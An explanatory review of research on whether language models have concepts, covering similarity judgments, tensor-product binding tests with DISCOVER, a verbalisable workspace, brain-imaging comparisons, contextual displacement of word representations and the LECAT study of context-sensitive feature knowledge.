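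Training on images didn't help in this study, and was associated with a slightly less human-like map after the researchers controlled for other differences. This appears to contradict the result Xinhua reported, but few of the 77 models were trained on images, so neither result is conclusive.

Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much more capable model from 2026. Several weaker open models produced more human-like maps than it did, and even FastText did notably well. Among the open models, those with higher scores on general tests usually had more human-like maps, with correlations of up to 0.74. GPT-5.4's result suggests that this trend doesn't continue indefinitely. The study used only the triplet task, however, so its results don't show whether a current model's answers would agree across tasks.

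### Why the results seem to conflict

Studies disagree partly because they use different models. GPT-3 was poor at many things that later models do easily, possibly including rating similarity on a scale. Results also depend on whether researchers use a model's answers or its hidden states. A model can give implausible similarity ratings even when its hidden states are well organised. It can also choose sensibly between lizards and hammers without anyone knowing what in the network produced the choice.

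The contrast between Shani's results and Xu's is more interesting, because both teams looked at vectors and used models from the Llama family. Their results agree on coarse categories but differ on finer distinctions. Shani and colleagues found almost no trace of typicality, while Xu and colleagues could predict how people rank animals by speed or size. The simplest explanation is that Shani's team used words with little or no context and measured their distance to a category's name, while Xu's team gave the model a description of each concept and looked for particular features. If so, the models have a good deal of graded knowledge, but distance from a category name such as "bird" doesn't capture it.

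Models and people may still differ in how they judge typicality. People readily say that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, without being told which features to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap with abstract words, and models came much closer to people when the question named the kind of experience. In both cases, the models seem to have relevant information but don't weigh it as people do by default.

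### Concepts unlike ours

Because of these differences, some researchers suggest that models have concepts, or something like them, but of an unfamiliar kind. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think models have internal features that work much like human concepts. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It responds most strongly only when the bridge is present.

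They find it strange that a model uses so many different mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the sum at about 92 and another to compute its last digit, 5. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses one pathway that responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, and another that responds to Jordan's name and favours basketball. Even Othello-GPT combines its representation of the board with narrow rules of thumb, such as one that applies only when a player moves to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied.

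The mechanisms also vary in quality, from memorised text to general rules, and a poor one can override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but models are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd (for example, all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions). Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model used a general principle or a collection of shortcuts.

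One reply is that human concepts are a patchwork too, since people draw on prototypes, remembered examples and causal theories for the same category. People also rely on shortcuts. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that the content of an argument affects reasoning in people and language models in much the same way, so the apples example doesn't distinguish people from models very well.

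Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts in parallel, but argue that people can also notice and override these shortcuts, and that people look for a few principles that explain many facts. They quote Einstein's view that science aims to cover the most facts with the fewest hypotheses.

Physicists look for a single principle that explains many cases, but most people don't think about birds this way. Someone can have the concept BIRD for a lifetime without looking for a principle that unites robins and penguins. The preference for a single principle may matter for deep understanding, or for deciding how far to trust a model, without being necessary for having a concept. Several mechanisms can support a single concept as long as they work on the same representation. The two pathways for Michael Jordan seem to do this, because both affect the same feature for basketball.

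The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests that the ways in which models succeed and fail unlike people and animals point to aspects of human thought that earlier research largely overlooked, and that these aspects may be essential to what we mean by "concept". One such aspect could be agreement across tasks. Before language models, psychologists had little reason to ask whether a thinker who correctly listed a lizard's features would also judge sensibly what a lizard is like.

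Models could be unlike any natural intelligence and still have concepts. Tree experts and novices organise trees differently, yet we credit both with the concept OAK and say only that their conceptions of it differ. Incoherence would be a stronger reason to doubt that models have concepts. If a model's descriptions of lizards, its similarity ratings and its odd-one-out choices were unrelated, it would be hard to say that they all came from one concept, LIZARD, however human-like each set of answers looked on its own.

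## Whether models bind concepts into structured thoughts

A model could organise its knowledge of dogs and men exactly as people do and still be unable to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The two sentences contain the same concepts and differ only in who is the agent (who bites) and who is the patient (who is bitten). To think both thoughts, a thinker must link DOG to one role and MAN to the other, which psychologists call binding. A system that registers only which concepts are present, a "bag of concepts", would represent the two events identically.

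Language models can answer simple questions about who bit whom, so their hidden states must carry some information about roles. A model might encode this information with one representation of dogs that it attaches to different roles, or with unrelated vectors for dogs that bite and dogs that get bitten. In the second case, it would be hard to say that a single concept, DOG, occurred in both kinds of thought.

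### Replacing hidden states with an equation

To find out which form networks use, McCoy and colleagues developed a method called DISCOVER for small networks in 2019 and extended it to large language models in August 2026. DISCOVER is used to test whether an equation that explicitly binds fillers to roles can reconstruct an entire hidden state, whereas a probe reads one piece of information from a state that may contain much more.

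The experimenter starts with a guess about what the fillers and roles are. For "the dog bit the man", the fillers could be the words and the roles could be subject, verb and object. DISCOVER then approximates the network's hidden state E with a sum of tensor products:

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here f_i is the vector for a filler and r_i is the vector for its role. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's own space. A training procedure adjusts all these numbers so that the equation's output matches the real hidden states as closely as possible. A filler such as "dog" has the same vector in every role, and a role's vector doesn't change with its filler.

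In the last step, the experimenter replaces the real hidden state with the equation's output and continues running the network. If the network still gives the right answer, the equation has captured the information the rest of the network uses.

The simplest case is a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half writes the reversed list from it. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the network still reversed at least 99.98 percent of new lists after the substitution, in each of ten training runs. When every letter had the same role, which discards the order of the letters, the network did very badly. Positions counted from the right worked nearly as well as positions counted from both ends, but positions counted from the left did not, which makes sense because the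 network has to write the last letter first.

These failures show that the equation can't fit just anything. A larger equation doesn't always fit better either. A version in which each letter's role depended on its two neighbours had 729 roles, but it fit worse than the version that counted positions from both ends, which had 21. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The bag of letters fit those networks well, so the method can also detect when a network does not bind.

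### Seven models and four domains

A language model has no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the hidden state of the full stop, which can draw on every word before it. They studied seven open models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reproduce the sentence word for word from that hidden state alone.

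The decoders were always right on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", even when they received the equation's output in place of the real hidden state. Any of 80 occupations could be the subject or the object, so guessing could not explain the decoders' accuracy. With longer sentences of varied grammar, the equation worked better when the roles were word positions than when they were grammatical roles. The hidden state at the full stop apparently encodes word order more than grammatical structure.

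Because the decoders were new networks, this experiment shows that the information is present in this form, but it doesn't show that the language models use it. In a further experiment, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b had to produce the answers itself. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, working out what a short program returns, and three language tasks: turning active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions. The researchers replaced the hidden states with substitutes at every word and every layer of each problem, leaving only the fixed instructions unchanged. GPT-OSS's accuracy with the substitutes was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. Its normal accuracy was at least 94 percent except on syllogisms, where it was 76 percent.

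In the most successful equation, each word's hidden state also held the words before it, with roles suited to the task. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the state for "poet" would also contain "spy" as the subject. Equations did worse if each state held only its own word or if the roles were word positions. When GPT-OSS performs a task on a sentence, its hidden states therefore seem to reflect the sentence's grammar and not just its word order.

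### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If a hidden state really is a sum of bound pairs, an experimenter should be able to take out one pair and put in another. Take "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To make the lawyer the clever one, McCoy and colleagues subtract the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective:

$$E' = E - W(\text{clever} \otimes \text{subject adjective}) + W(\text{clever} \otimes \text{object adjective})$$

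GPT-OSS then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Across 31 types of edit in the six tasks, the model gave the answer that fit the altered input 90.3 percent of the time. The table shows some of these edits.

| Edit | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 98% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | "The economists stopped the polite tourists" becomes "The polite economists stopped the tourists" | 98% |
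| Move a relative clause from object to subject | A clause beginning with "who" attaches to the other noun | 96% |
| Change which variable a program uses | A function acts on list x instead of list y | 96% |
| Move a letter between lists in a program | A letter leaves one list and joins the other | 95% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | A phrase such as "near the gardener" attaches to the other noun | 89% |

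Moving a relative clause is a demanding edit because it changes many pairs at once and may require one verb in the answer to switch from singular to plural.

When the researchers edited only the target word's hidden state, replacing one filler with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word, but to spread information about its role across the words that follow. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

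These edits provide the kind of evidence that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks could not provide. "Clever" is a part of the representation that an experimenter can move from the doctor to the lawyer, and the model's later processing depends on which of them it is attached to.

### Pairings that the equation had never met

With enough adjustable numbers, the equation could still have assigned unrelated vectors to "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings while fitting the equation. For example, they fitted it to sentences that contained "scientist" but never as the subject, then tested it on sentences in which a scientist was the subject. The equation can get these right only if the model combines "scientist" and "subject" in the same way as it combines other words and roles.

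The researchers compared the results with a strict standard: how well an equation could do with no systematic way of combining words and roles. If three words in a sentence appeared in roles that were new to the equation, elimination could still show which three words and which three places were left over, and chance would put them in the right order one time in six (1/3!). DISCOVER did substantially better than this for all seven models' full stops and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the exception being arithmetic. When the researchers built artificial networks that deliberately lacked systematic binding, the method failed on unseen pairings, as it should.

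The language models had no doubt read about scientists as subjects in pretraining, so the experiment tests how they represent familiar combinations, not whether they can handle a word in a new role. Small networks often can't do this. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject, and the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. As in the word2vec example, training may have organised only what it covered. If so, a network could have compositional representations and still fail Evans's generality constraint for combinations outside its training.

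### How much a good approximation proves

A good fit shows that some equation of this form is sufficient, but the model may use a simpler one. For example, an equation that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. The fit also doesn't single out the tensor product, because all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of McCoy and colleagues' equation. Nor does it show how the model produces these representations, since a transformer has no built-in step that computes a tensor product. The researchers compare their work to describing a feather's structure without studying how feathers grow.

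The equation also leaves some of the variation in hidden states unexplained. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to three language models' hidden states at the full stop, using simple sentences about people in various occupations. It accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation, compared with more than 90 percent for models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors. The rest could be noise or information that other tasks need.

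Even so, Zhang and McCoy could use the equation to calculate probes for the subject, verb and object without training any probes on the hidden states, and the calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones. The calculated subject and object probes share a single vector for "chef", whereas separately trained probes could rely on unrelated vectors. The accuracy of the calculated probes is therefore evidence that a filler stays the same across roles, which is one of the properties expected of a language of thought.

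McCoy and colleagues give two reasons for their limitivism, the view that networks only approximate symbol systems. First, nearly 10 percent of the edits failed. Second, the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71 percent of the longer sentences from the real hidden states but 96 percent from the equation's output, even though it was trained only on the real states. The researchers conclude that the real states contain a noisy version of the structure and the equation's output contains a clean one. This is plausible, but the decoder only has to copy out a sentence, and the model may use what looks like noise for something else, such as judging whether the sentence is likely to be true.

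A short conventional program could also do all the tasks perfectly. Turning a sentence into the passive requires a grasp of grammar but not of the event. In "the man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject, but the dog is the agent, the one that does the biting. A model could therefore keep perfect track of subjects and objects without representing who did what to whom.

### Earlier evidence of binding

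Before 2026, researchers mostly studied how models link items that a prompt mentions together. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models use binding identifiers. If a prompt describes a green square and a blue circle, the model attaches one abstract tag to "green" and "square" and a different tag to "blue" and "circle". To find the colour of the square, it retrieves the colour with the matching tag. These tags record which items belong together without a separate vector for every possible pair. In 2025 Feng, Steinhardt and Stuart Russell used probes to extract whole propositions from hidden states, which brought researchers closer to reading what a model represents as true.

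Also in 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues described a symbolic mechanism that language models had developed for abstract reasoning. The researchers tested the models on patterns such as A-B-A, in which the last item repeats the first whatever the items are. Some components in the early layers replaced the items with abstract variables, based on how the items related to one another. Components in the middle layers predicted which variable should come next, and later ones retrieved the item that the variable stood for. This mechanism is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study that Gottlieb and colleagues cited as evidence that transformers do not use variable binding. The GPT-OSS edits that changed which variable a program used also count against that study.

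### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

People can usually say who bit whom in something they have just read, because they hold the event in mind while they speak. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something comparable in several versions of Claude. They searched each hidden state for concepts that the model was in a position to mention, whether or not it went on to do so. To find them, they measured how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ affects the model's final hidden states, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

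$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right] \qquad v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$$

The model uses the vector u_w to calculate the probability of the token w. The result, v_w, is a direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to output w at some point. No more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the hidden state that these few directions can express. They argue that it works as a workspace, a small store that many other processes can draw on.

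In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model named rugby instead. The workspace typically holds only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in a concept's vector, but it has far more influence on the model's reports than the rest. Swapping only the workspace part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when only the remainder was swapped.

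These active words resemble the labels in working memory that Shea identifies with concepts. But Shea also requires the labels to combine into thoughts, and a list of active words doesn't show whether "dog" is the agent or the patient.

### Testing the workspace for roles

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the workspace records roles in three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was further trained to follow instructions.

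Their sentences varied a person's role independently of the person's position in the sentence. The doctor is the agent, the person doing the treating, in both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor". Swapping the two people in each sentence makes the lawyer the agent. In this example, the researchers asked the model who had treated someone. It gave "doctor" a probability of over 99 percent in both sentences where the doctor was the agent, and of 27 and 8 percent in the other two. The model therefore responded to the role, whatever the word order. The main set had 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a teacher and a student, and also included relative clauses and other constructions.

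Dawlah and colleagues then trained probes to tell agents from patients, using either the full hidden state or only part of it. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence; guessing would score 50 percent.

| What the probe could use | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
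| Random directions, as many as in the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The row for random directions is the crucial control for size. The researchers used the 16 most active workspace directions, whereas Qwen's full hidden state has 5,120 dimensions. Sixteen random directions carried slightly more information about roles than the workspace directions did, so the small number of directions can't explain why the probe failed on the workspace.

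A probe might also fail because it is too simple. Tensor products multiply roles by fillers, but a linear probe only adds up numbers. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tried probes that could multiply pairs of numbers, and varied how strongly training penalised large weights. The workspace still did no better than the random directions.

Successful probes also need controls, because a powerful probe can memorise its examples. A common check, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does as well on those, we learn little about the hidden states from its success. As another check, Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs of people and tested them on the third. Even probes of the full hidden state then fell to 28 percent at the end of the sentence, well below chance, which the researchers attribute to their test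 setup. At the word for the person, probes of the full state scored 59 to 64 percent, and probes of the workspace scored 51 to 52 percent.

So the scores near 98 percent mostly show that a probe trained on doctors and nurses can distinguish a doctor treating a nurse from a nurse treating a doctor. They are weak evidence of a general representation of agents. DISCOVER's success with unseen pairings is better evidence that models represent roles independently of fillers, partly because its sentences used 80 occupations, whereas a probe trained on only two pairs of people has little chance to separate the role from the people.

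### Steering, removal and the exception

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change roles by adding a vector to the hidden state. In the two Gemma models, this shifted the answers towards or away from a given person. If a model binds roles, the shift should depend on whether that person is the agent or the patient, but the difference between the two cases was no larger than with a vector for someone not in the sentence. It is hard to conclude anything from this because the editing method failed a check. Swapping one word's workspace direction for another's, as Gurnee and colleagues had done with sports, barely changed the answers of any of the three models.

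The last experiment deleted the ten most active workspace directions from a hidden state and tested whether the model could still tell who had done what. The model also had to say which participant matched a professional description, to check whether the deletion had damaged its grasp of the people involved. The control was to delete ten random directions. Qwen3.6-27B was hardly affected. Gemma-3-12B got worse at naming the agent when the deletion was at the word for the person, but it also got worse at matching people to professions, so the result doesn't show that the deletion affected binding specifically.

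Gemma-3-27B-IT was the exception. Deleting the workspace at the word for the person reduced the model's accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent, but it still matched people to professions 92 percent of the time. Two other versions of the method for finding the workspace gave similar results, while deleting random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. Deleting the workspace at the end of the sentence had no effect. This model is larger than Gemma-3-12B and the only one trained to follow instructions, so either difference could be responsible.

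The exception is puzzling because probes found almost no information about roles in this model's workspace. The deletion shows that the model needs something in the workspace to answer questions about roles, but it may represent the roles themselves elsewhere. For example, the workspace might help the model connect a role to the word it has to output.

The method may also have made roles hard to detect. Each workspace direction stands for a single token in the vocabulary, and no token means "the doctor, as the one who did the treating". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses concepts that take several tokens to express. Even if the workspace is only a bag of concepts, the full hidden state is not. A model could form a structured thought in one part of its hidden state and hold the words for reporting it in another.

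### Word order in brains and models

People and models could both bind concepts, yet binding could affect how they represent a sentence in different ways. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026), a brain-imaging study in the journal eLife, bears on this. It compared sentences that share most of their words but differ in who does what. (James Fodor, the first author, is not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) One sentence was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and in a related one, the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

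Thirty people read 108 sentences four times each in a scanner and answered occasional questions to show that they were paying attention. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two sentence vectors were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. The main comparison used the 918 pairs of sentences that came from the same set and so shared many words.

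For these pairs, a model that averaged the word vectors had a correlation of −0.204 with responses in people's language areas. It treated sentences with exchanged roles as nearly the same, whereas people's brains responded to them quite differently. Five transformers averaged −0.045. A model with a separate vector for each role, such as agent or location, reached 0.070, and one that represented each sentence as a graph of relations reached 0.047. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which had few words in common, word averages did about as well as transformers.

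That last result may explain why earlier studies reported a good match between language models and brains. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) found that the match depended mainly on the meanings of the content words, and much less on word order. Sentences that vary freely in topic are a weak test of whether a model represents roles correctly.

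### Does the brain study conflict with DISCOVER?

James Fodor and colleagues say explicitly that a negative correlation is not evidence that transformers ignore who did what, and their own results include evidence against that conclusion. To build the model with a vector for each role, they had GPT-4 label the roles in every sentence. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were in meaning, its ratings for the 918 pairs correlated at 0.838 with those of several hundred people, higher than any other method they tried.

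The brain study measures how much changing roles alters the whole sentence vector, while DISCOVER tests whether the roles can be recovered and whether the model uses them. These measures can give different results even for a perfect tensor product. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the subject role was (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), so with "chase" left out as before, the representations of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have a cosine similarity of 0. If the object role is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the similarity rises to 0.8, but who chased whom can still be recovered exactly. A model with role vectors like these would look insensitive to word order in the brain study but pass every test in the DISCOVER paper.

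The studies also used different models and different vectors. Most of the transformers in the brain study were older systems designed to produce a single vector for a sentence. The researchers also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which did poorly in most layers, but they averaged its vectors across all tokens. Averaging could blur the roles if they are spread across the tokens, as the edits to GPT-OSS suggest.

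Another reason not to read the low correlations as a failure to understand is that people's own ratings of the sentences' similarity had about zero correlation with the brain activity. The raters plainly knew the difference between bringing equipment to a director and bringing a cameraman to some equipment. James Fodor and colleagues suggest that the raters, who saw many similar pairs side by side, were doing a different task from the people in the scanner. If so, some of the difference between transformers and brains could also come from the task.

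The brain study is therefore better evidence about whether models represent sentences as people do than about whether they bind concepts at all. Swapping the director and the cameraman seems to change people's representation of the whole event considerably, whereas the sentence vectors in the transformers tested depended mostly on which words the sentence contained.

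## How context changes a concept inside a model

When McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, they used the same vector for "clever" in both places. But people's concepts often seem to change with the occasion. In an example from *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983), someone thinking of a basketball may always think of it as round, but its ability to float may come to mind only when water is nearby. Yet people must share enough of the concept BASKETBALL to talk about basketballs, and the concept must stay much the same from one step of reasoning to the next. It is hard to see how a concept can change this much and still be stable enough for both.

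### Categories made up for the occasion

Barsalou studied an extreme case, the ad hoc categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". Their members may have little in common apart from the goal. Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket are all things to take from a burning house, though the dog is otherwise much more like mammals outside the category than like the stereo or the blanket. Ad hoc categories therefore cut across the clusters of attributes that Rosch described, which ordinary categories such as birds follow.

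Barsalou asked 20 students for the first four examples that came to mind for each of nine common categories, such as fruit, and nine ad hoc ones, such as ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. Together, the students named an average of 37 different examples for each ad hoc category and 20 for each common one, which suggests they had no well-practised lists for the ad hoc categories. But when another 12 students rated how typical the examples were, they agreed about as well for the ad hoc categories as for the common ones. The average correlations between two raters were 0.56 and 0.50 respectively, and the difference was not significant.

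A category can have better and worse examples without a long history in memory. Barsalou proposed that people work out typicality when they need it, for fruit as well as for escape plans, by comparing each item with the idea of the category they have in mind. Barsalou later found that an item's typicality in an ad hoc category depends on how well it serves the category's goal. A good example of a food to eat on a diet has almost no calories, even if most foods people eat on diets have plenty.

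### Is every concept made up on the spot?

In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) took the idea much further, suggesting that the stability of concepts may be an illusion. They proposed that people construct every concept afresh each time they use it, from the cues and surroundings at that moment, so a concept differs with each use.

Taken literally, this makes reasoning hard to explain. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works only if "slower than" means the same thing throughout. Casasanto and Lupyan accept that communication is only "good enough", and could say that inference, too, needs only a close match. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, replied that "concept" here covers both what a person has stored,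 which is stable, and what the person constructs from it on a given occasion, which depends on context.

Language models have a fairly literal version of this distinction, because a word's initial vector is fixed but its hidden states depend on the text before it. Those hidden states are therefore hardly ever the same twice, so it is more useful to ask whether they change in an orderly way than whether they change at all.

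### How far a prompt moves a word

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these changes in 23 base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:", and into five others that asked about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation involving it, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The word always came at the end, so its hidden state r could draw on the whole prompt. The displacement of a word w is the difference that the prompt makes:

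$$\phi(w) = r(w, \text{new prompt}) - r(w, \text{neutral prompt})$$

A prompt about the senses displaces the hidden states of "carpet" and "hope" differently, whereas a strict reading of the linear representation hypothesis implies that it would add the same vector for perception to every hidden state. In the four models that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, the direction that best captured the differences between displacements accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation, so one such direction is not enough to reconstruct how each word moved.

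The 7 to 15 percent describes only how the displacements vary around their average, so it leaves out whatever they have in common. A typical displacement was between about 38 and 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees apart. Each prompt evidently moves all the words partly in a shared direction and partly in a way specific to each word. This may be why researchers can often steer a model by adding one vector to its hidden states. Hu and colleagues regard such steering as a useful approximation that leaves out the word-specific part.

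The word-specific part of the movement is related to what the words mean. Words whose word2vec vectors are close to those of many other words, which Hu and colleagues call high lexical density, moved less than others (the correlations were between −0.22 and −0.32). Concrete words such as "carpet" moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words such as "hope" did (−0.21 to −0.41). But concreteness did not consistently predict how far a word moved, because that correlation was positive in some layers and negative in others. The strongest of these correlations explains only about 17 percent of the variation in the words' rankings.

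Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts, which have little basis in perception, vary more across contexts. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because it compares a word with other words in the same prompt. It shows that a prompt affects "hope" in a more unusual way than it affects "carpet", not that "hope" varies more from one prompt to another.

### Stability in the relations between concepts

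Hu and colleagues think that the relationships between concepts stay stable. Each model has its own axes, so two models' hidden states can't be compared number by number. But a researcher can list how similar every pair of words is in each model, then score how well the two lists agree, from 0 to 1. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths. Agreement was similar in a test of 40 words that compared how 100 Wikipedia passages containing the same word relate to one another. Agreement was much lower when the researchers scrambled the prompts, so it depended on the context making sense.

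The displacements agreed well enough for the researchers to use one model to predict another. To predict how "lemon" moves in model B, they found out which words move like "lemon" in model A, then averaged those words' displacements in B:

$$\hat{\phi}_B(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_A(w, w_j)\,\phi_B(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_A(w, w_j)|}$$

Here s_A is the similarity of two words' displacements in model A. Suppose s_A is 0.9 for "lemon" and "lime" and 0.1 for "lemon" and "treaty". If "lime" moves by (2, 1) in model B and "treaty" by (0, −3), the predicted displacement of "lemon" in B is (1.8, 0.6), close to that of "lime". Using Qwen2.5-7B as model A, the researchers predicted the displacements of held-out words in three models from other companies. The predictions were consistently better than chance for both distance and direction, and shuffling the similarities removed the advantage.

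This suggests an answer to half of the puzzle. If two people's concepts of lemons change in the same way when the conversation turns to cooking, they can understand each other even though neither has a fixed concept. However, the models learned from overlapping text, so some agreement is expected. Hu and colleagues compared different models given the same prompt, so their results don't show whether a single model keeps its concepts stable from one occasion to the next. Testing that would require comparing the relations between words in one prompt with the relations between the same words in another, within one model.

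### What is left of the fixed vector

Hu and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the view of Piantadosi and colleagues, which they say treats concepts as static vectors. The findings rule out a simple version of that view, in which the hidden state for "dog" is always the same point with something added for the context. But Piantadosi and colleagues already propose that different functions process the stored vector, and a function that depends on the prompt could also shift each word's vector differently.

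The findings matter more for how researchers look for concepts, because any vector they extract for DOG is the vector for dogs in some particular context, even if that context is just the word by itself. A probe or an edit that works in one kind of prompt may therefore work less well in another. Hu and colleagues didn't edit any hidden states, so they haven't shown that the displacements affect what a model writes.

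### Red airplanes and broken ones

Whether models adjust to context in what they write is the subject of Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*. People know that airplanes are fast, that red airplanes are just as fast, and that airplanes with broken engines are not. The researchers tested whether models know such things by measuring how strongly they expect the word "fast":

$$G = \log P(\text{fast} \mid \text{context}) - \log P(\text{likeliest token} \mid \text{context})$$

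G is 0 if "fast" is the likeliest next token and negative otherwise. If "fast" has a probability of 5 percent after "Airplanes are" and the likeliest token has 20 percent, G is log(0.05/0.20), or −1.39. If these become 1 and 25 percent after "Airplanes with broken engines are", G falls to −3.22. A model that uses its knowledge flexibly should produce this order:

$$G_{\text{strong engines}} > G_{\text{airplanes}} \gtrsim G_{\text{red}} > G_{\text{broken engines}} > G_{\text{slow}}$$

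The last context, "Slow airplanes are", contradicts "fast" outright. Mun and colleagues tested 199 category-feature pairs, such as lemons and yellow, on two families of base models whose training data is public. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and the two OLMo 3 models have 7 and 32 billion. A model that guessed at random would pass each comparison about half the time.

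| "Fast" should be more likely after | than after | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines | Airplanes | 82% for the smallest Pythia, 50% for the larger OLMo 3 |
| Airplanes (or about equally likely) | Red airplanes | 71% for the smallest Pythia, up to 95.5% for larger ones |
| Red airplanes | Airplanes with broken engines | 45–58% at all sizes |
| Airplanes with broken engines | Slow airplanes | 10–24% at all sizes |

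Larger models did worse on the example with strong engines. Mun and colleagues suggest that these models have more firmly memorised the plain statement that airplanes are fast. But a model with 14 million weights can't store much knowledge about engines. Its 82 percent probably comes from the word "strong" or "engines" making "fast" more likely, so the larger models may not have lost any real understanding.

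The larger models' success with red airplanes is also less impressive than it looks. A model that made "fast" less likely whenever anything was added to "airplanes" would pass that comparison and fail the one with strong engines. A model might do this because writers seldom state the obvious. Someone who mentions an airplane's strong engines is probably about to say something more interesting than that it is fast, and a model that is better at predicting text should be better at predicting this.

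The very low pass rates for broken engines against slow airplanes probably have a simple cause as well. Opposites often occur close together in text, so "slow" may make "fast" more likely even where "fast" makes no sense. The 199 pairs also include stereotypes, such as "men" and "childish", where the expected order reflects a common prejudice rather than knowledge about the category.

### Teaching a model about valins and pezzdens

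To find out how training text affects these results, Mun and colleagues trained a model with 68 million weights from scratch on simple children's stories. They inserted stories about two invented categories: valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. In one version of the training data, these stories only repeated the fact. In another, they explained when it holds and when it doesn't. For example, a flood makes valins poor, or a prize means they aren't. A third version described only exceptions, without explaining them, and a fourth mixed all the kinds of story.

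The model trained on repetition passed the comparison with irrelevant details, such as short valins, 90 percent of the time. But it made "poor" more likely after "valins with no money" than after "valins" only 3 percent of the time. The model trained on stories that gave reasons passed these two comparisons 35 and 62 percent of the time, respectively. Training on exceptions alone largely prevented the model from learning that valins are poor. The mixture narrowly did best overall, with a pass rate of 51 percent across the four comparisons, compared with 47 percent for repetition.

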